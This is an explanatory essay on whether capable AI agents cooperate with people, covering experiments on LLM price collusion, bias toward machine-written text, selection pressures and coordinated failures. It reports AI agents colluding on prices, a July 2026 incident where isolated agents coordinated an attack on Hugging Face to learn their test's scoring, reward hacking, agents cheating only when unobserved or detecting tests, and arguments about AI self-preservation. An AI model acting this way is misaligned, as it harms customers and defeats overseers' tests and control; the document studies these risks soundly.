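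People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents, and also less with cooperative agents, which kept every promise. Participants often cheated the cooperative agents, although they rated them as more trustworthy than people. Those who met cooperative agents were divided over whether other participants would repay the agents' generosity or exploit it, while those who met fair agents mostly expected others to cooperate.

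People cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, as the fair agents did. This isn't a good reason to build agents that lie, because the personas also differed in what the agents wrote and how they played, and the broken promises may have had nothing to do with their success. The experiment does show that changing an agent's disposition, without making it more capable, can change how people treat it.

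Some language models behave much like the cooperative persona. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of their decisions when they kept the same partner, but only 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the models cooperated more than people did, and a Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) also describes models whose cooperation hardly depended on the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating. A partner who notices this can safely exploit such a model. Many newer models instead defect almost every time in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

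### How two sellers can keep a price high

Sellers can collude without ever speaking to each other. Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost them $1 a unit, and each sets a price every day. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a market in which a seller who charges *p*₁ while her rival charges *p*₂ sells

100 × e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / [e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1]

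units. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller. Multiplying her sales by *p*₁ − 1 gives her profit. Three pairs of prices show the sellers' dilemma:

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| $1.65 | $1.92 | 41.0 | 19.7 |

The competitive price is $1.47, where neither seller can gain by changing only her own price. A single owner of both shops would charge $1.92, which maximizes their joint profit. But if both sellers charge $1.92, either can cut her price to $1.65 and gain 7.2 that day at her rival's expense.

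The threat of punishment can prevent this. If the rival would respond by charging $1.47 from then on, a seller who cuts her price earns 41.0 once and 22.3 on every later day, instead of 33.8 every day. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, she does better to keep her price high if the weight she gives to the next day is at least

(41.0 − 33.8)/(41.0 − 22.3),

or about 0.39. A shorter price war can also be enough if the sellers are patient. Customers pay about 30% more than the competitive price, although nobody has made an agreement that a court could find.

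In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could learn by themselves to charge more than the competitive price, punish a rival's price cut and then return to the high price. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates how profitable each price will be in each situation and adjusts those estimates by trial and error.

Other researchers have questioned how to interpret results like these, since a program that hasn't tried enough prices may also get stuck at a high one. The programs also needed long and costly training, and a rival could easily exploit them, so they were unlikely to spread among real shops.

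### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need such training. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in this market for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or that the rival was a program. The agents could not message each other.

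The prices depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When one version mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, the average price was $1.69 and the average profit 28.6, both well above the competitive level. The other version repeated that profit was the goal and led to even higher prices, sometimes above $1.92, with profits close to the maximum.

The agents learned nothing new from the first version. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with either version whether a lower price would sell more, the agents said yes in all 20 trials. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. Agents with the second version wrote more often about avoiding price wars and responded more strongly when a rival changed its price.

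To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on average, while a sentence about undercutting the rival lowered it by about as much. Both replacements also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

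Fish and colleagues also told agents that early profit was better than late profit, which should have made punishment less threatening. The average price stayed at about $1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often. A shopkeeper who wanted to compete honestly could therefore write reasonable instructions and still overcharge customers.

### Whether stronger models collude more

AI sellers need some capability to cooperate on price. Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had five models each set prices in a market with no competitors. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs, while the other four models never did. A model that can't find the best price on its own is unlikely to sustain a good one when it has a rival.

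*Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) found a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 charged more than the competitive price in over 98% of rounds, while open-source models mostly charged less. Under one set of instructions, the small Llama-3.1-8B sold below cost for most of the experiment. This helped customers, but the model priced low because it was bad at selling, so its prices are little evidence of whether it would have colluded if it could. Mistral 7B, another small model, usually stayed a little above the competitive price.

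Among models that can do the task, greater capability doesn't clearly lead to more collusion. In 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, about halfway between the competitive and maximum levels. GPT-4 had come close to the maximum with the same instructions. The agents' memory system had also changed, so the change of model may not explain all of the difference.

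Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, compared inexpensive models from four developers in a market with four sellers. The main measure was the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers captured:

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (maximum profit − competitive profit).

Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79%, and four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%. DeepSeek's model captured 24%. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano captured nothing, because its prices drifted so high that too many customers stopped buying.

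Lee concludes that the tendency to collude depends on the model rather than on its capability, which the experiment held roughly constant. But differences in capability may still have affected the results. Claude Haiku's developer charged 20 times as much for input text as GPT-5-nano's did, and GPT-5-nano's failure to settle on a profitable price looks like a lack of skill. The difference in behavior between Gemini and DeepSeek, whose input prices were much closer, is better evidence of a difference in disposition.

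Mixing models didn't reliably protect customers. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets Lee compared them with, because Gemini started with a high price and kept it high. The other models often charged a few cents less and took its customers, and Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek. Differences in model size may not prevent collusion either. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a larger model can lead by setting a high price while a smaller one follows.

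Some evidence also comes from a study of human managers, cited by Fish and colleagues. Managers with higher cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with lower skills overestimated the profit from undercutting and started more price wars. This fits the Warwick experiments on intelligence, except that here the skill that benefits two partners harms their customers.

### Favouring text written by machines

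AI systems might also disadvantage people without acting strategically. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of products, academic papers or films from short descriptions, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item a language model had described, and did so more often than people shown the same kinds of pairs.

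The comparison with people matters because the machine-written descriptions may have been better. If quality were the whole explanation, people should prefer them just as strongly, unless people and models judge quality differently. The models gave up nothing by choosing them, so this wasn't cooperation in the strict sense. The same preference could still harm a job applicant who writes her own letter if an AI system reads it, even if the system doesn't recognise the other letters as machine-written.

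Companies could also exploit such preferences. *Institutional AI* describes research in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. Their strategies complemented each other, and buyers lost out even though the companies had no agreement.

### The Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with each other, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their test's scoring software worked.

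One such incident proves that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale against people's wishes, but not that greater capability made them want to. Weaker agents might have been just as willing but unable to help, or they might never have had the chance to communicate. The agents' training and the importance of the score could also explain their behaviour. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give weaker and stronger agents the same goal and opportunities, then count how often each group coordinated and how often it didn't, because runs without coordination don't get reported in the news.

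## Whether the argument from evolution applies to agents built by developers

Rescher's conclusion was about evolved creatures. Greater intelligence might weaken their bonds by helping them gain at others' expense, reducing their need for each other, or making them less willing to follow shared rules. Learned agents differ from evolved creatures in ways that affect all three possibilities. They have no kin, and they haven't inherited guilt, affection or a fear of exclusion. Many are copies of a single model. Their developers choose how capable to make them and which behaviour to reward.

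These differences could help or harm cooperation. An agent with no hunger and no children has less reason to cheat, but it also lacks the feelings that stop many people from cheating when nobody is watching.

### Where a private aim could come from

A villager who wanted only what was best for her village would use her intelligence to protect the fish stocks, not to take extra fish. Intelligence leads to cheating only when an agent's aims conflict with the group's.

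A learned agent may get a selfish aim from its owner. An assistant whose job is to maximise one household's catch has as much reason to overfish as a selfish member of that household.

Training can also produce an aim that nobody intended. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, expecting this to make it finish quickly. Instead it circled through the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire. A more capable agent would probably have found this loophole sooner.

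Language models may also pick up selfish habits from the human writing they learn from. Hammond and colleagues mention vengefulness, self-serving judgements about what is fair, and the mistaken belief that one side can gain only if the other loses.

Finally, an agent might seek power or its own survival as a means to some other goal, since it can't achieve much once it is switched off. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, considers this argument weak, pointing out that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But chess programs are a poor guide to more general systems. Boudry and Friederich (2024) note in *The Selfish Machine?* that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems that have one.

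Capability therefore makes an agent better at pursuing whatever aims its training and instructions have given it. This fits the very different dispositions of two very capable models. OpenAI's o3 withheld information it could have shared freely, while Claude Fable 5.1 valued almost any partner's credits as highly as its own.

### How much a capable agent would need people

Cooperation between people and AI systems could also weaken without any ill will if the AI systems stopped needing people. Comparative advantage, which let Ana gain by buying baskets from the less able Ben, may be less reassuring here than it seems.

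Suppose an AI system can write 100 units of code or make 100 checks in an hour, while a person can write 1 unit or make 4 checks. Each check takes the AI as long as writing one unit of code, but takes the person as long as writing a quarter of a unit, so both can gain if she makes checks and trades them for the AI's code.

Her 4 checks would have taken the AI 0.04 hours. She won't accept less than 1 unit of code for them, because she could have written that much herself, and the AI needs 0.01 hours to write it. An hour of her work therefore saves the AI at most

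0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 hours,

or 108 seconds. If they share the gain equally, she receives 2.5 units of code instead of 1, and the AI saves 54 seconds.

The AI's saving shrinks as it becomes faster at both jobs, even though the person works as well as before:

| Units of code or checks the AI can produce in an hour | Time it would need for 4 checks | Time it needs to write 1 unit of code | Most it can save from an hour of human work |
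|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 minutes | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 100 | 144 seconds | 36 seconds | 108 seconds |
| 1,000 | 14.4 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 10.8 seconds |

These figures leave out the effort of coordinating. The AI has to explain the job, read the results and correct any mistakes. At 100 units an hour, it gains nothing from the trade if this work takes more than 108 seconds.

The AI's time may not be scarce either, because its owner can run another copy. If an hour of AI time costs $10, the AI does four checks for 40 cents. Nobody would pay a person more than that to spend an hour on the same checks, so people could remain useful but be unable to earn a living.

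Hendrycks argues that AI systems would return people's favours only as long as people had something to offer them. He observes that humans cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens.

However, a check by a person may be more useful than one by another copy of the AI. If every copy overlooks the same kind of mistake, adding more copies won't help, but a person might notice it. Hendrycks accepts that human variety could be useful at first, but thinks it would stop helping once AI systems were better than people in every respect. He compares this to adding toddlers to a jury of adults, which doesn't make the jury more accurate. His comparison works only if AI systems differ enough to catch each other's mistakes.

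AI systems could also need people for reasons unrelated to skill. A law might require a human signature, or people might own the power stations. According to idw, a German science news service, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg imagine a future in which people provide AI with energy and the means of reproduction while AI handles information. Their idea is speculative, and such dependence would last only as long as people controlled what the AI systems needed.

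Identical copies of an agent have no comparative advantage over each other, because each forgoes writing the same amount of code to do one check. They can still benefit from working at the same time or having different information, and agents from different developers may have different strengths. As AI systems become more capable, they can also offer each other more. Needing others less therefore threatens cooperation between AI systems and people much more than it threatens cooperation among AI systems.

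### Whether common training gives agents common rules

If one model drove every car in a city, it would probably treat red lights the same way at every empty junction. The cars could then predict each other well, but a pedestrian who trusted the light could not predict them.

Copies of a model may therefore share more norms than people do. Hammond and colleagues leave open whether agents with similar training data can reason about each other better, and whether they would use this ability to cooperate or collude. The cat-and-dog experiment suggests that shared training isn't always enough, since GPT-5.2 did badly even when it knew its partner was an identical copy. Models may agree more easily on norms that people often write about, such as keeping promises, than on what an arbitrary light signal means.

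Agents that share the same judgement also make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance per day of deciding that a safety rule doesn't apply. If they decide independently, about ten break the rule on a typical day, and the others can notice and correct them. If they always make the same decision, all 1,000 break the rule on about one day in 100, leaving no agent to enforce it. The average number of violations is the same in both cases.

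Real copies would fall somewhere between these extremes, because they receive different instructions and information. But Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to rely on a few similar models, which would share biases and security weaknesses. They suggest using more varied models and monitoring agents for signs that they are behaving alike. This would make simultaneous failures less likely, but could also make it harder for agents to settle on common conventions.

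### Whether developers can choose an agent's disposition

A developer can encourage cooperation by making an agent's reward depend partly on how well its partner does. Suppose an agent values each point its partner earns at λ times one of its own. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a cooperative partner is worth 3 + 3λ to the agent and defecting is worth 5, so cooperation is better when λ is greater than 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1 + λ, so cooperation is better when λ is greater than 1/4.

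An agent with λ above 2/3 therefore always cooperates, however well it reasons. It cooperates even with a partner who always defects, and then earns nothing for itself.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi used moral rewards to train a small language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One reward was the two players' total payoff. Another penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, but not for retaliating against one who had defected. Moral training could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

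Developers can therefore change a disposition without making the model less able to play. But the new games closely resembled the original, and the model was far smaller than leading systems. Liu and colleagues' retraining also carried over to new games, again in a small model. Neither experiment shows whether such training would still work on a much more capable model facing an unfamiliar temptation with real consequences.

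Disposition and capability may also be hard to separate in practice. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which language models played a bargaining game repeatedly and criticised their own play, which was meant to improve their skill but also made them more aggressive. Some dispositions may appear only after an agent is able to act on them. For example, an agent may start deceiving people only once it can do so reliably, so a developer who tested an earlier version would find it honest.

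Hammond and colleagues recommend testing whether agents cheat their partners when the situation implies that nobody is monitoring them. The test is sensible, but an agent that understands how developers choose between models may also realise that it is being tested.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation

People rely on more than good character to get others to cooperate. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit technology organisation, gives an example in *Skim the Manual*. Bob wants to buy a gourd from an anonymous seller for 10 shekels, but she would have no reason to deliver it once he had paid. Bob can foresee this, so he doesn't pay. Both do better if an escrow service holds the money until she proves she has delivered it.

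A contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma in a similar way. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects on a cooperative partner must give that partner 3 points. Defecting on a cooperator then earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than the 3 earned by cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 3 = 3 points, more than the 1 earned by also defecting. Each player now does better by cooperating, even if she cares only about her own score.

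A mediator is a program that players can allow to choose for them. If both players use it, it cooperates on behalf of both. If only one does, it defects for her. A player who uses the mediator gets 3 points instead of 1 if the other player uses it too, and otherwise does as well as if she had defected herself.

*CoopEval*, the 2026 study in which recent models almost always defected in single games, also tested contracts, mediators, reputation and repetition. Contracts and mediators were the most effective at making capable models cooperate. Repetition was much less effective when partners changed. The mechanisms became more effective when successful agents spread through a population, whereas the more cooperative GPT-4o died out without them. Competition can therefore favour cooperation if the rules reward it.

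These results come from four games and a limited set of models. There is some reason to expect contracts and mediators to work on stronger models too, because they rely on agents recognizing their own interests, and a better reasoner should understand a fair contract at least as well.

In the experiments, however, the contracts covered every possible move and the software always enforced them. An agent in a real market could look for moves that its contract didn't cover, and a more capable agent would probably be better at finding them.

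Contracts also do little for people who have nothing to trade. The Foresight Institute suggests that players of any level of intelligence could continue to support a system of voluntary cooperation. Under such a system, people could refuse bad offers, but their right to refuse wouldn't give a much more capable AI system a reason to offer them good terms.

### Whether competition selects for selfish agents

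Even if one developer trains its agent well, less scrupulous agents from other developers can spread if customers prefer them. Hendrycks argues that natural selection applies to AI systems because they vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that gives it an advantage. Companies that use such agents may therefore outcompete those that don't.

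The strength of this effect depends on how large the advantage is and how often owners replace their agents. Suppose 1 agent in 100 breaks rules, and this makes it 2% more profitable than the others. If agents spread in proportion to profit each time owners replace them, the rule-breakers will make up half the population after about 232 rounds of replacement. With a 20% advantage, they need only about 25. If fines and lost customers outweigh the extra profit, the rule-breakers die out.

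Hendrycks also uses kin selection, in which animals evolve to help their relatives. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping a relative tends to spread when

*rB* > *C*,

where *B* is the benefit to the relative, *C* is the loss to the helper and *r* is how closely they are related. For identical twins, *r* is 1. If we treat copies of a model in the same way, selection favours helping another copy whenever the benefit exceeds the loss. People get no such advantage, and Hendrycks remarks that we are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems.

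The comparison with evolution is loose, because copies of a model don't have offspring. Developers usually keep or discard the whole model, so one copy's failure may not matter if it helps the others succeed. Selection could then favour cooperation among copies, including cooperation that harms people.

He also uses "selfish" very broadly, to cover any behaviour that helps an AI system spread at people's expense, even if the system does not intend this. An AI system can count as selfish because it does a clerk's job well enough to replace her. So even if such systems spread, that is not evidence that they would betray their owners.

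Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks draws conclusions about all selection from the effects of blind selection. People decide which AI systems to build, sell and discard, much as breeders decide which dogs will have puppies. Many breeds are gentle because breeders didn't breed from dogs that bit people. AI developers can likewise remove systems that show signs of selfishness.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. But they are less confident that people will remain in control. In passages that Boudry quotes, they point out that breeders usually choose traits such as the taste of milk, which don't make an animal harder to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that allows people to control animals.

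They add that people who use or adapt a model may undo the developer's choices. A company may want an obedient model, but a website might prefer one that keeps visitors hooked, and a criminal might prefer one that evades security filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, and that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce a single dangerous type. Thousands of people bred dogs without a central plan, and the dogs turned out very varied.

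Boudry is right that such choices aren't blind, but an agent that cheats others to serve one person is a bad partner even if someone chose it deliberately. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army may want lethal AI systems. Both sides expect competition to produce some agents that harm outsiders. They disagree mainly about whether agents will come to pursue their own survival against their owners' wishes.

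Deception makes that last question harder to answer. A selfish agent that understood how people selected AI systems could pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so its deception wouldn't explain how selfishness evolved. But Hendrycks's argument requires only a little selfishness at the start. Suppose 80 of 100 candidate models are honest, 15 cheat openly and 5 cheat only when unobserved. A test that removes every open cheat raises the share of hidden cheats from 5% to about 6%. One test makes little difference, but repeated selection could make hidden cheats common if they also performed better than honest models.

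Everyone in this debate accepts that AI systems that copied themselves without human control would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues compare attempts to remove them with antibiotics, which leave the most resistant bacteria to multiply. Boudry agrees that such systems would be very hard to eliminate, but expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

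Little direct evidence exists on how selection affects learned agents. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which language models played a social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. In their summary, Claude populations continued to cooperate about 80 to 90% of the time. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini populations were unstable and often fell below 60%. The models had similar capabilities, so the effect of the same selection pressure evidently depended on their dispositions. However, the models date from 2024, and a few simulated generations are weak evidence about years of competition between companies.

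### Failures that no single developer controls

Agents can also cause harm together when each one works as its developer intended. In the flash crash of May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances but didn't cause it. No developer could have found the problem by testing one program alone.

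Hammond and colleagues showed a slower failure by having GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The model could use the articles to answer about 96% of factual questions correctly at first, but fewer than 60% after eight rewrites. They also cite a simulation in which one malicious image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents.

Making agents more cooperative wouldn't necessarily prevent these failures, and an agent that trusts its partners may pass on a harmful message more readily. Hammond and colleagues suggest monitoring whole networks, introducing new models gradually and pausing interactions when behaviour becomes extreme, as stock exchanges pause trading. A single developer can test its own agents against a variety of partners, but most of these measures require developers, users and regulators to act together.

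### Whether selection could favour cooperation

Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, argues that evolution would make advanced AI more cooperative. He starts from the premise that extra resources usually matter less to those who already have plenty. A forager with more food than she can use loses little by feeding a hungry neighbour, who may save her life by feeding her when she runs short.

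Suppose the benefit of having *x* units of a resource is ln *x*, the natural logarithm. If an agent with 100 units gives 10 to an agent with 10, the giver's benefit falls by ln(100/90), or about 0.11, while the receiver's rises by ln(20/10), or about 0.69. If each is equally likely to be the richer one next time, both benefit from an agreement to share. As agents become richer, giving away the same amount reduces their benefit by less.

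The argument depends on what the agents value. An agent that must maximise profit or beat a rival may value its thousandth unit of a resource as much as its first. Giving away 10 units then harms it as much as it helps the recipient, so sharing creates no joint gain.

Vallstrom's evidence about people is mixed too. In some experiments, people accepted unequal offers more readily when the total sum was larger, which he counts as cooperation. But when the recipient had no power to refuse, people gave away a smaller share of larger sums. He also suggests that we see no signs of AI systems colonising the galaxy because advanced systems are cooperative and have no need to expand, but we would also see no signs if no such systems existed.

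His computer simulations show how generosity could spread among selfish agents. The most cooperative agents got the most cooperative partners, so an agent could later recover what it gave up in a generous offer. Offers rose above half of the total when those partners added to the proposer's gain, and otherwise settled at about half. But every agent in the simulations had a partner. Capable AI systems that could choose their partners might share generously with each other and leave people out.
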